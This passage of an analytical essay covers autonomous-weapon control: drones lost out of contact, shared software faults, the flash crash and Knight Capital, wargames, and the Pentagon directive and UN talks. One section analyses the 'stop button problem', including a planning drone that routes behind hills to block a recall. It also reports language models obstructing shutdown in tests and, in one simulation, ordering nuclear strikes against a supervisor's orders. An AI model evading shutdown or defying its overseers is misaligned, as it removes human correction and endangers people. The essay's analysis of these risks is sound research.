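American policy has partly addressed the problem. The 2012 version of the Department of Defense directive required designers to make sure that, if communications failed, semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned aircraft and vehicles would not select and attack new targets by themselves. The 2023 version no longer contains that requirement, though a weapon that started picking its own targets would hardly fit its definition of semi-autonomous. The department now requires that a weapon unable to complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended must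 end the engagement or obtain further input from an operator. Without a link, it has to end the engagement. But a weapon still within its limits may carry on after losing the link. CSIS reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the department 90 days to update the directive, so these rules may change.

### Three aircraft out of contact

The best-documented losses of control after take-off involve remotely supervised aircraft, which people were supposed to direct throughout the flight. These cases are useful evidence about communication links and how aircraft behave when they lose them, because an autonomous weapon with a stop command relies on the same kind of equipment. However, none of the three aircraft described here chose its own targets, and none of the accounts mentions an attack by an aircraft that was out of contact.

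On 2 August 2010 the US Navy was testing a Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter of about 1.4 tonnes, in Maryland. Operators lost contact about 75 minutes after take-off. The Navy had programmed the aircraft to return to base if it lost contact, but it flew north-west and entered the restricted airspace around Washington, as FlightGlobal (2010) reported. It went 32 or 37 kilometres in the wrong direction (FlightGlobal's figures in kilometres and nautical miles don't agree). A Navy spokesman said the aircraft was about 40 miles (64 kilometres) from the capital and that controllers had been without contact for about 20 minutes, according to CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*. They regained control by switching to another ground station.

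The Navy blamed a "software anomaly", restricted the aircraft's flights and wrote a correction. AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace* quotes another officer as saying of the program for returning to the airfield, "That did not happen as planned." The spokesman said the aircraft had flown for about 1,000 hours without a similar incident, but lost-link software runs only when the link fails, so hours flown with a good link hardly test it.

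On 13 September 2009, operators lost control of a Reaper drone during a combat mission over Afghanistan. It stayed on a course that would have taken it out of Afghan airspace, so a crewed aircraft brought it down in a remote area, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*. The statement gives no cause for the loss of control. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010) summarises further details that the New York Times reported a year later from Pentagon documents released by WikiLeaks. The Reaper was armed and heading for Tajikistan, and repeated attempts to regain control had failed. An F-15E fighter destroyed its engine with a missile. At the last minute, the operator regained control and steered the Reaper into a mountainside.

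In October 2024 a Russian S-70, a stealth drone that weighs more than 20 tonnes, came down near Kostyantynivka in eastern Ukraine. Video appears to show a Russian fighter shooting it down. Analysts thought the Russians had probably lost control of it, possibly because of Ukrainian jamming, according to the BBC's *Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine*. Unnamed Russian officials said instead that the drone had malfunctioned on a test flight and its escort had shot it down for safety, according to Russian news channels cited in Jennings's *Ukraine conflict*. The wreckage contained munitions, which suggests a combat mission but doesn't rule out a malfunction. Neither government had commented officially when these accounts appeared. The BBC's report assumes the Russians also wanted to keep the drone out of enemy hands, but Ukrainian investigators were soon examining the wreckage.

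In the Reaper and S-70 cases, the last means of control was a fighter that could catch the aircraft and shoot it down. That is possible with a large aircraft that stays in the air long enough to be intercepted, but not with a small munition 20 seconds from its target. A force that launches hundreds of these munitions also can't send an escort with each one.

### Whether a weapon could disregard a recall

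Colijn and Podar argue that a weapon could also receive a valid order to stop and disregard it because the order conflicts with the weapon's goal. In their scenario, commanders try to recall a unit after a confrontation has calmed down, but the unit keeps operating because it treats the recall as contrary to its objective, "defend at all costs". Colijn and Podar call this the "stop button problem". The scenario is hypothetical, and they cite no weapon that has behaved this way.

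A drone's software could avoid a stop command without any fear of death or wish for freedom. For example, it might compare many possible plans and pick the one expected to destroy the most radars. A plan in which the operator stops the drone halfway destroys fewer radars than one in which the stop command never arrives. If flying behind a hill blocks the radio, the software may choose that route because it scores higher. This requires software that can plan ahead and predict the effect of a stop command. The Harpy doesn't have such software, and neither does a drone that merely follows a marked vehicle.

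Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell studied when a planning machine would leave its off switch alone, in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). In their model, a machine tries to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the machine off. Let U be the value of the action to the human, with switching off worth 0. If the human always decides correctly, waiting is worth

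E[max(U, 0)],

where E means the average over everything the machine considers possible. Acting at once is worth E[U]. Waiting can never be worth less, because the human lets the good actions through and replaces the bad ones with 0. It is worth more if the machine thinks the action might be bad and might be good. A machine that is certain the action is good gains nothing by waiting.

But people make mistakes, and when they do, waiting has a downside. In an example with invented values, an attack the commander wants is worth 10 and an unwanted one is worth −30.

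| Machine's probability that the commander wants the attack | Act at once | Wait for a human who is always right | Wait for a human who is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 8 | 6.6 |
| 99% | 9.6 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

If the machine is 80 per cent sure of the human's goal, it does better by waiting as long as the human is right more than 57 per cent of the time. If it is 99 per cent sure, the human has to be right more than 97 per cent of the time. The machine's incentive to accept the off switch therefore weakens as it becomes more certain of the human's goal or as its estimate of the human's judgement falls.

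This result offers only limited reassurance about weapons. Suppose a machine puts the probability that it should attack at 99 per cent when the correct figure is 80 per cent. It calculates that attacking is worth 9.6 and that waiting for an operator who is right 90 per cent of the time is worth 8.9, so it attacks. With the correct probability, waiting would have been worth more than three times as much as attacking. A machine whose goal is simply to destroy radars, with no doubt about whether its commander still wants that, has no reason in this model to accept a stop order. The same is true of the "defend at all costs" weapon.

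Engineers can connect the stop command to an independent safety monitor, so that the planning software, whatever its incentives, has no part in the decision to stop. The monitor can act only if the command reaches it, so engineers would also have to prevent the software from choosing routes that block the radio signal, for example by forbidding any route out of contact with the operator. In jammed airspace, that rule could leave the weapon without a permitted route.

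Researchers have found that, in artificial tests, some recent language models obstruct attempts to shut them down. Nobody has publicly identified a fielded weapon that reasons about whether to obey a stop order, but weapons could develop this problem if armed forces let general-purpose models plan attacks. In the weapons now in use, a stop order is much more likely to fail because of a jammer, a wrong key or a fault in the lost-link software.

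## Many weapons running the same software

A jammer or a wrong key can make an operator lose control of one weapon. A common fault, a defect shared by every weapon running the same software, can do this to a whole fleet at once. The fleet's average failure rate may still look excellent despite this risk, because it doesn't show whether weapons fail one at a time or all together.

### One failure or a thousand

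Suppose a force launches 1,000 weapons in one night, and each has a probability of 0.001 of attacking something its operators did not intend. If the weapons fail independently, a few may fail that night, but rarely more than four. If the only danger is instead a common fault, with a probability of 0.001 of affecting all of them, either none will fail or all 1,000 will.

| Weapons that fail | Independent failures | Common fault |
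|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 99.9% |
| One | 37% | 0 |
| Two to four | 26% | 0 |
| Five or more | 0.4% | 0.1%, and then all 1,000 |

Both cases average one failure a night, but the one in which all the weapons fail together is probably worse, because 1,000 wrongful attacks are likely to do more than 1,000 times the harm of one. After a single stray attack, commanders can ground the remaining weapons and look for the cause. They can't do that if all the weapons fail within ten minutes. An army can also carry on after losing one vehicle to its own weapons, but may lose the battle if it loses hundreds.

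A shared fault has some advantages over independent faults, because almost every night passes without an accident and one correction fixes every weapon. Real fleets probably have both kinds of fault. If a tenth of each weapon's risk comes from a shared fault, all 1,000 weapons fail together on one night in 10,000, which would never happen in practice if their failures were independent.

A force could run half the fleet on one program and half on another. If each program has a 0.001 risk each night of a fault that affects every weapon running it, and the faults are unrelated, 500 weapons fail on about one night in 500, but all 1,000 fail on only one night in a million. Using two programs costs more, and it helps much less if both teams trained their models on the same photographs.

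### How a fault reaches every weapon

Shared code is the simplest way for many weapons to fail at once. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) cites a retired general's account of eight American F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific. When they crossed the international date line, all their onboard computer systems shut down, and the Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. The date line was well known, but testing had not revealed what the software would do there.

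Shared training data can have the same effect. If a model has learned from one set of photographs to associate bare ground with radar vehicles, every drone with that model has the same weakness. An update can install a new defect throughout a fleet overnight. An enemy who captures the key to the command channel can send every weapon the same false order. Scharre notes that malicious software can also get in during maintenance, so cutting the radio link does not fully protect a weapon.

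These routes differ in how suddenly the weapons fail. The drones with the faulty model fail only when they come across a lorry on bare ground, so the first mistakes may give some warning, whereas a date in the software or a forged command can affect every weapon at once.

### Scharre's argument about operational risk

Scharre leaves law and ethics aside and assumes that an autonomous weapon works properly under most conditions. He argues that it will still fail eventually, because engineers can't check every way the parts of a complex system may interact with each other and their surroundings. He takes this idea from Charles Perrow, who called such failures "normal accidents".

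The harm then depends on the weapon's "damage potential", the damage it could do before somebody corrects it. This grows with the power and number of its munitions, the area it can reach, the speed of its attacks and the time people need to intervene. Scharre wants commanders to consider the combined damage potential of all weapons of the same type in use at once, since a flaw in one is probably present in the rest.

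A weapon that needs a person's approval for each attack can fail just as often, but that person can stop approving attacks after the first bad one. Scharre thinks human intervention kept the Patriot's two mistakes in 2003 from turning into many. The day after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it. Scharre argues that a Patriot nobody could halt might have shot down far more friendly aircraft.

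He accepts that one human mistake can kill many people. But different people often judge the same situation differently, so thousands of them are extremely unlikely to make "precisely the same mistake in precisely the same way".

People who share training and information vary less than this suggests. The airline pilots in the simulator all acted on the same false fire warning, and in Central Command's account the Patriot operators all misidentified the F/A-18. Scharre's comparison still seems right about what happens after a mistake. Soldiers who learn they have hit their own side usually stop, whereas the Patriot's software could not detect that it had shot down a friendly aircraft.

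His remedy becomes harder to apply as fleets grow. An operator who spends ten seconds on each approval needs almost three hours to approve 1,000 attacks. A force that wants to approve and launch them all within a minute needs about 170 operators, or has to let one approval cover many targets.

### When opposing weapons react to each other

Two fleets can also cause a disaster together when neither has a defect. Suppose side A's drones answer each shot with *a* shots, and side B's answer with *b*. One accidental shot by A leads to *b* shots from B, then *ab* from A, and the number is multiplied by *ab* each time both sides answer again. If *a* and *b* are both 2, and each answer takes three seconds, the tenth answer comes after 30 seconds and consists of 1,024 shots. An officer who needs a minute to understand what is happening can't prevent it.

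If ab is less than 1, the exchange dies out. One side can sometimes bring this about alone. If B answers every attack with two of its own, but A's drones answer only two attacks in five, ab is 0.8. Breaking Defense reports that expert players in a tabletop game run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety protocols for uncrewed aircraft and vessels even if China rejects or breaks them.

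Real forces run out of ammunition and respond less regularly than the model assumes. But the model shows why neither side can predict the result from its own software. Each side would need to know both a and b, and as Scharre points out, competitors are unlikely to share their algorithms. This means they can't test the two together before a crisis. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* summarises the resulting fear of "flash wars", a name that recalls the stock market's "flash crash".

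### Two accidents in the stock market

On 6 May 2010 an investor used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on an American share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. It therefore sold more when other programs traded more, even while prices were collapsing.

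It had sold about 35,000 contracts, worth some $1.9 billion, by 2:45 p.m., according to the official report quoted by Mother Jones (2010). The Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 per cent within minutes. At 2:45:28 the exchange's software stopped trading in these contracts for five seconds, and prices stabilised when it resumed. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits the pause with starting the recovery. The company has an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the timing is consistent with its account. The cause of the crash is less certain. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and Scharre thinks several factors probably combined to cause the crash.

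The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes a different kind of accident, at the American stockbroker Knight Capital in 2012. Knight installed new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed one, which still contained a program the firm had stopped using in 2003. On 1 August, orders arrived with a marker that activated the new code on seven servers and the old program on the eighth. Years earlier, Knight had moved the counter that stopped the old program when an order was complete, so the program kept trading. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

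At first the fault affected only one server. Knight's staff then tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which caused those to run the old program too. Knight had installed the code in stages over several days, but this could not reveal the problem because the new kind of order did not exist until 1 August. An armed force that updates its weapons a few at a time could likewise find nothing wrong until the enemy does something new.

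Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected it to anything that could stop the trading orders. A cap on attacks that exists only in a commander's written order would be just as ineffective.

Both accidents are imperfect analogies for war. An exchange can stop all traders at once, and competing firms answer to the same regulator, but in war, as Scharre observes, there is no arbiter who can call "time out". Exchanges can also cancel some mistaken trades, whereas a strike can't be undone. In other ways, the comparison makes the danger look greater than it is, because Knight's servers completed about 1,500 trades a second, while a drone has to fly to its target and may carry only one warhead.

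### What happened in wargames

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, published in 2020 by the American research institute RAND, describes a wargame about this problem. The lead researcher, Yuna Wong, explains the design in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). In the scenario, China was the dominant power in its region while the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance against it, and all sides had autonomous systems. Wong's team wanted to find out whether decisions at machine speed could make a conflict escalate at machine speed.

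In the game, the speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. The team had speculated that robots might destroy one another without anybody caring much, but the fighting eventually killed people, and Wong says that "it was a different game after that". The players had also changed how autonomous their systems were to signal resolve, so part of the danger came from a human choice to give up some control as a threat.

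RAND calls the report exploratory. One game can reveal a path to escalation its designers had not thought of, but it can't show how probable that path is. The scenario also began with rival powers in a crisis, all equipped with the technology in question.

Later experiments have mostly put language models in the role of national leaders. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) summarise two of them in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five models make decisions for simulated countries. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action, although peaceful actions were more common. In 2025 Xu and colleagues reported similar results for 12 newer models, including nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

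The models in both experiments are now old, and a model that plays a president is very different from a drone that matches images. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describe a more recent game in which AI players ran two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. They say nobody knows yet where the escalation comes from, so it's hard to tell if it would carry over to real systems or is a product of how researchers set up the games.

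### The push for larger numbers

On 30 September 2026 the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to supply all the armed services with drones and robots. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, he said that "we need both quality and quantity". Drones cause an estimated 70 per cent of Russian casualties in the war in Ukraine, which supports the case for quantity.

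Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports the timetable from a memo of 30 November. The officials in charge were to send guidance to the forces by 4 December, consult Congress about the command's powers by 31 December, and nominate a commander by 7 January 2027. They want the command to reach its first operational stage by 1 October 2027. Vincent writes that creating a command needs a new law, but the National Law Review says the president can create one under existing law and must then notify Congress within 60 days. The National Law Review's account is more convincing because it cites the provision, though the special budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants may need legislation.

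The command covers unmanned systems in general, so many of its drones may have pilots who choose every target. But the Army has separately ordered faster work on "autonomous fires", which would include artillery or missiles, to field them by the 2028 fiscal year. A single command could encourage the services to share software, which would make shared faults more likely. But the National Law Review expects the services to keep most of the purchasing, so this may not happen.

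Ukraine made its drone forces a separate branch of the military in 2024, and Russia did the same in 2025. Ukraine's AI and machine-vision systems come partly from competing companies, which probably limits how far one fault could spread. Russia has the V2U, but it is not publicly known how many of these drones search for their own targets. Even less information is available about China. Wong said in 2020 that China seemed very committed to investing in autonomous systems, but that is little evidence of what its weapons can do or how many share the same software.

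### Could such a failure start a war?

The fear of a mass failure is fairly well supported. Machines running identical software make the same mistakes, the F-22s and Knight's servers show how a fault can affect many machines, and armies want more weapons than people can watch individually. The evidence that a mass failure could start an accidental war is much weaker, and comes mostly from analogies and games. None of the incidents described here began a war between countries at peace.

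Sceptics can also argue that governments decide whether to continue fighting after the first exchange. The United States and Iran did not go to full-scale war over the airliner the *Vincennes* shot down. Careful organisations can run dangerous machines safely for decades. Scharre reports that the US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, but has never lost one certified under the safety programme it started in 1963. He doubts that every armed force could apply such standards to all its autonomous weapons.

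These are good reasons to think that most failures would not lead to war. They are weaker in a crisis, when governments are more likely to have armed weapons close to the enemy and to assume the worst about an attack. The lack of past cases is also weak evidence, because there is no public record of two large fleets of autonomous weapons facing each other.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction instead of an attack, because a real first strike was unlikely to consist of only five missiles. He was right. Sunlight reflected off clouds had caused the satellites to register launches. Scharre notes that it is unclear what Petrov's superiors would have done if he had reported an attack. They could have telephoned Washington, but might not have believed the answer.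 A government whose weapons shared a fault would have an even harder time convincing its enemy that the attacks were accidental, because hundreds of attacks in the same minute would look planned.

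## Rules that require human control

A government can forbid its own forces to use certain autonomous weapons, or agree with other governments on common limits. Either way, someone has to check whether a given weapon complies. Suppose an inspector receives two drones from the same production line. One attacks only vehicles that a pilot has marked, while the other picks vehicles by itself. They have the same camera, radio and warhead, and differ only in a software setting that a technician can change in a minute, so the inspector could take both apart without learning which is which.

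Rules about a weapon's hardware are much easier to check than rules about its software or the people who use it. A munition whose only sensor is a radar receiver can't recognise people, whatever its software does, and a small fuel tank limits how long it can search. But most of the rules that governments have adopted or proposed concern software or users.

### What the Pentagon asks of its own weapons

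The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that, contrary to several news reports, US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense directive instead requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In 2018 the US government explained that "appropriate" is a flexible term, and that the right level can differ between kinds of warfare and even between functions of one weapon. The Congressional Research Service adds that this judgment requires broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but does not require manual control. An officer who knows the search area well and orders the launch of a Harpy could meet that standard, much as McFarland would argue.

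The directive's rules for the operator's display are more concrete than its requirement for an appropriate level of judgment, which no inspector can measure. The display must make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the weapon will perform, report the weapon's status, and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. An inspector could ask a trained crew at the screen what the weapon will do next. The Patriot crews' headquarters might have failed that test in April 2003, when an order to prepare the launchers caused one to fire.

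The people who use the weapon must follow the law of war and their rules of engagement, and their service must certify that they have trained to use it. Commanders must use the weapon as its testers and reviewers approved.

The directive's main rule for the weapon after activation is that it must end the engagement or seek further input if it can't keep to its commander's limits of time and area. An inspector could test this by setting a boundary, putting a target just outside it, cutting the radio link and checking whether the weapon holds fire. But the directive sets no maximum area or time, so a nine-hour search of a whole province complies if that is what the commander wanted.

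For weapons that use AI, the department's ethical principles also call for the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". Read strictly, this would rule out an AI drone that nobody can reach once jamming cuts its link. The directive does not specify how strictly to apply this principle. The principle does not cover a Harpy without AI, although an operator without a data link can't recall it either.

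The department also sets no numerical standard for how safe a weapon must be. Its directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking. Accepting some risk is reasonable, since a weapon that never fires is useless, but without a numerical standard two reviewers could disagree about whether the same test results are good enough to pass.

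### Senior review and its exemptions

The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve an autonomous weapon before its formal development begins. The weapon needs approval again before the forces receive it, this time with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. The directive exempts several kinds of weapon, and the table shows how the directive's categories apply to some examples.

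| Weapon and use | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles under the crew's supervision | No | Supervised local defence against objects |
| The same gun, set to fire at people | Yes | The exemption covers only objects |
| Drone that attacks a vehicle its pilot has marked | No | Semi-autonomous |
| The same drone with a mode for finding its own vehicles | Yes | One of its intended modes is autonomous |
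| Munition that searches an area for radars | Yes | An autonomous attack, not local defence |
| Jammer that picks which enemy equipment to disrupt | No | Neither lethal nor kinetic, and aimed at objects |

Some of these distinctions depend on how crews behave. A homing missile that finds its target only after launch can count as semi-autonomous if its crew follow procedures that make it likely that only the selected target is in view when the seeker switches on. If they ignore the procedures, the missile may home in on another target, as a Patriot interceptor did with the F/A-18. Inspecting the missile alone would not show whether the crew followed the procedures.

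Under the directive, a modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. For smaller changes, testers only have to check that critical safety features still work. Before fielding, makers must show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly to correct unintended behaviour. This is sensible, because a shared fault can endanger a whole fleet until somebody fixes it. But quick reprogramming also lets a force turn the approved weapon into a different one overnight. Commanders may not do that without permission, and the people best placed to notice a breach are inside the department, where the testing office has lost most of its authorised posts.

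It is hard to tell how much the senior review restrains the Pentagon. In March 2019, more than six years after the Pentagon introduced the review, a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet had to undergo it, according to DefenseScoop (2023). Either the department had not tried to build anything outside the exemptions, or the exemptions covered what it wanted to build. A Pentagon expert said in August 2023 that the process had started, but officials would not discuss particular weapons. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for "urgent military need".

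The Congressional Research Service says Congress has since required a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, due until the end of 2029. The secretary must also report each waiver to the defence committees within 30 days, with the reasons, a description of the weapon and the expected duration, according to ETO AGORA's summary of the law. These committees are the closest thing to an outside inspector in the American rules, but they receive documents rather than the software, and some of the documents may be classified.

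### The order to revise the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered on 5 June that the directive be revised within 90 days and reviewed every year afterwards. It tells the military to adopt AI faster and remove unnecessary barriers to deployment. It also requires the AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines a system as controllable if people can monitor its actions and their results and correct it when needed. The correction could come during an attack or after it. If an air force studies each Harpy strike and then edits the signal library, the Harpy would seem to count as controllable, even though the air force can't stop it in flight.

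Another clause in the memorandum is more useful to an inspector. It requires contracts or other means to prevent companies from disabling the military's AI systems, or materially changing them without the government's knowledge and approval. This would give the government a better idea of which version its weapons run. The clause does not restrict changes the armed forces make themselves.

A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth, praising the 2023 directive for keeping weapons within a geographic area, letting people terminate their use, and making them robust against manipulation (Gallego, 2026). He doubted that 90 days left time for proper analysis and feared that a weaker directive would lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. If an American weapon killed civilians in an allied country, that country might close its bases or airspace to US forces, so an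 adversary would have a reason to cause such an accident by manipulating a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded in a hurry. He asked whether the department had assessed this danger, and whether its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had any staff working on preventing civilian harm.

Gallego objected to the revision before it was written, so the letter can't show that the revision would weaken anything. But DefenseScoop (2026) describes the memorandum as reversing several of the Biden administration's oversight requirements. The point about accidents that an enemy causes deliberately seems strong, because a few stickers can fool a classifier and an enemy would gain more from an American strike on an ally than from a missed target.

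The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026, but no revised directive had become public by early December, when Vincent reported the timetable for the new Autonomous Warfare Command. The department may have missed its deadline or issued a version that it has not published. The secretary has to explain any change to the defence committees within 30 days, so some members of Congress may know more than the public does. Everyone else can still judge American weapons only by the 2023 text.

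### A narrow ban and a wide one

The American directive regulates autonomous weapons without prohibiting them, while China has proposed a very narrow ban. In a 2022 paper for the expert group, China listed five characteristics of an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon. The weapon is lethal, works without human intervention or control throughout its task, and cannot be terminated once it has started. It also kills regardless of the conditions and the target, and learns from its surroundings until its abilities exceed what people expected.

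A weapon presumably needs all five characteristics to fall under the ban, since even a rifle is lethal. Probably no existing weapon has all five. A Harpy without a data link is lethal and nobody can terminate its flight, but it attacks only radars and doesn't learn. Hardly any army would want a weapon that killed its own soldiers as readily as the enemy's. A manufacturer could also avoid the ban by adding a stop command, even if jamming would block the command in any real battle.

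An inspector could confirm in a few minutes that a weapon has a stop command. This makes China's definition easier to check than the American standard of judgment, but only because nearly every weapon would pass. A state could therefore support China's ban and still develop almost any autonomous weapon.

The ICRC wants a broader ban, covering unpredictable autonomous weapons (roughly, those whose effects their users can't sufficiently understand, predict or explain) and autonomous weapons that target people directly. It would restrict the development and use of all other autonomous weapons. Just before the expert group's last session, the ICRC (2026) asked states to add to their draft the ban on targeting people and a rule that autonomous weapons may attack only objects that are military by nature, such as warships.

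The ban on targeting people is easier for an inspector to enforce with some sensors than with others. The Harpy's receiver detects radar signals, so it cannot be used to target people directly. A drone with a camera is much harder to check, because the software that recognises a lorry may also recognise a person, and its owners can add people to the target list or remove them with a short edit. The word "directly" in the ban also leaves borderline cases. A tank's crew may die in a lawful attack on the tank, but a target profile for a soldier's motorcycle will usually also match the rider.

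No natural threshold separates predictable weapons from unpredictable ones, since nobody can predict exactly which radar a Harpy will strike. Testers could measure unpredictability by showing trained officers 100 simulated scenes, asking them what the weapon will do in each, and counting how often they are wrong. States would then have to agree on how many wrong predictions to allow, and repeat the test whenever engineers retrained the model. Even so, the ICRC's proposal, unlike China's, would forbid weapons that armies may want.

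### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The expert group's mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", its chair said when he presented the final report, according to a United Nations transcript. The group adopted the report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report is the most detailed text on autonomous weapons that these states have agreed on, though it is not a treaty.

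The January 2026 draft placed its central idea, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", among the obligations specific to autonomous weapons (Acheson, 2026, *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*). The phrase combined two standards that had competed for years, since the American directive uses "judgment" and avoids "control". Both words were still in the text on the last day.

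The January draft also said that, after activation, a weapon should not be able to modify its mission parameters "significantly" without human intervention. Some participants in the consultation worried about that word, with reason. If a munition's software enlarges the search area by 5 per cent an hour, each step looks insignificant, but after nine hours the area has grown by 55 per cent. An inspector would need a numerical limit and a statement of whether it applies to each change or to their combined effect.

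Participants had other complaints about the draft. Acheson, who writes for the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, reports them with some sympathy. The draft recommended testing, training and legal reviews but did not require them. It allowed states to develop and acquire prohibited weapons for training and countermeasures. It also dropped earlier wording about predictability, reliability and traceability. Some participants also wanted any update to an AI system to automatically trigger new training for its users.

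The wording on legal reviews seems to have become stronger by September. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey said shortly before the adoption that the paragraph on reviews was among those that use the word "must". But Turkey also declared that "must" only restates obligations that each state already has, and that Turkey has not joined the 1977 treaty on the conduct of war that obliges its parties to review new weapons. It added that references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control, and that weapons may act autonomously within parameters a person has authorised. On that interpretation, the text would change very little about how Turkey builds or uses the Kargu-2.

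One decision by the group does help an inspector. The chair recorded that the description of an autonomous weapon depends on what it "is capable of", and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals to base the description on purpose or main function. A maker therefore can't exempt a drone that selects its own targets by calling it a piloted drone. The Pentagon's rules, by contrast, can class such a drone as semi-autonomous based on the owner's intention.

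Even so, the exception for a specific group of targets that people have chosen themselves makes intention relevant again. The inspector couldn't tell from a drone's software whether a brigade had identified one formation or merely told its drones to look for tanks, and would need the brigade's orders too.

### Five days in Geneva

States then had to decide what to do with the text at the CCW's review conference, which began on 16 November 2026 and ended early on the 21st. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, had proposed negotiations on a legally binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, had counted over 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, 66 of them parties to the convention.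 In a UN General Assembly committee in October, 163 states had backed a resolution that called for negotiations on an instrument.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reconstructs how the conference weakened the proposal. At first a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had been added as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday the text referred to a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. Overnight this became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the proposal was to negotiate an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions, with no indication of whether it would be binding. Russia reportedly still objected, and by half past three "elaborate" had replaced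 "negotiate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

Løvold favours a treaty and blames both Russia and the United States. Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which relies on the Swiss broadcaster RTS, also reports that the two countries opposed binding rules. Russia's reasons are less clear than those of the United States. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind, which explains the delegation's vote but not the policy behind it. American officials have said that the United States may have to develop autonomous weapons if its competitors do, and a US paper of 2018 argued that automated targeting can strike military objectives more accurately and with less harm to civilians. These arguments against a general ban are weaker against a treaty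 that would forbid only weapons that target people and would still let a ship's gun stop missiles. Turkey had also said in September that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

The mandate that survived gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have, so a binding protocol remains possible. Anews reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but admitted that the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Løvold considers the result an empty process because the group decides by consensus, which allows any state to block a binding protocol in 2028, just as Russia blocked the use of a verb in 2026.

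Løvold's forecast seems more likely unless Russia or the United States changes its position. Nakamitsu is right that the experts can keep working on a text, which other states could later adopt outside the convention. Such a treaty would bind the armies and manufacturers of the countries that joined, but not those of Russia or the United States, and Turkey would probably stay out too. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports the UN human rights office's warning that armed groups and criminals could also obtain weapons that target people. Rules for manufacturers and exporters might reduce that risk even without the great powers.

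### Checking a program that can change

States bound by a treaty would want to know whether their rivals obeyed it. Turkey stated in September that nothing in the experts' report should require anyone to share source code or training data. Other governments with advanced weapons probably feel the same, since an enemy who has the code can look for ways to deceive the weapon.

Inspectors can detect a changed program without reading it. A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters, and changing even one character of the file changes the string. Testers could record the string for the approved software, and an inspector could later copy the software from a drone, calculate its string and compare the two. The inspector must not rely on the drone to report its own string, because altered software could report the approved one.

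Suppose a force owns 10,000 drones and has secretly altered 100 of them. Inspectors who choose drones at random must check about 300 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding an altered one. If the force has altered all 10,000, they need to check only one. Identical software therefore makes a fleet easier to inspect, although it also makes the fleet more vulnerable to shared faults.

A matching string proves that a drone runs the approved version on the day of the inspection, but not that this version behaves as its makers claim. The owners can also load another version once the inspectors have left. A force that retrains its models every week would need a new approval every week, or the strings would stop matching even if nobody had cheated.

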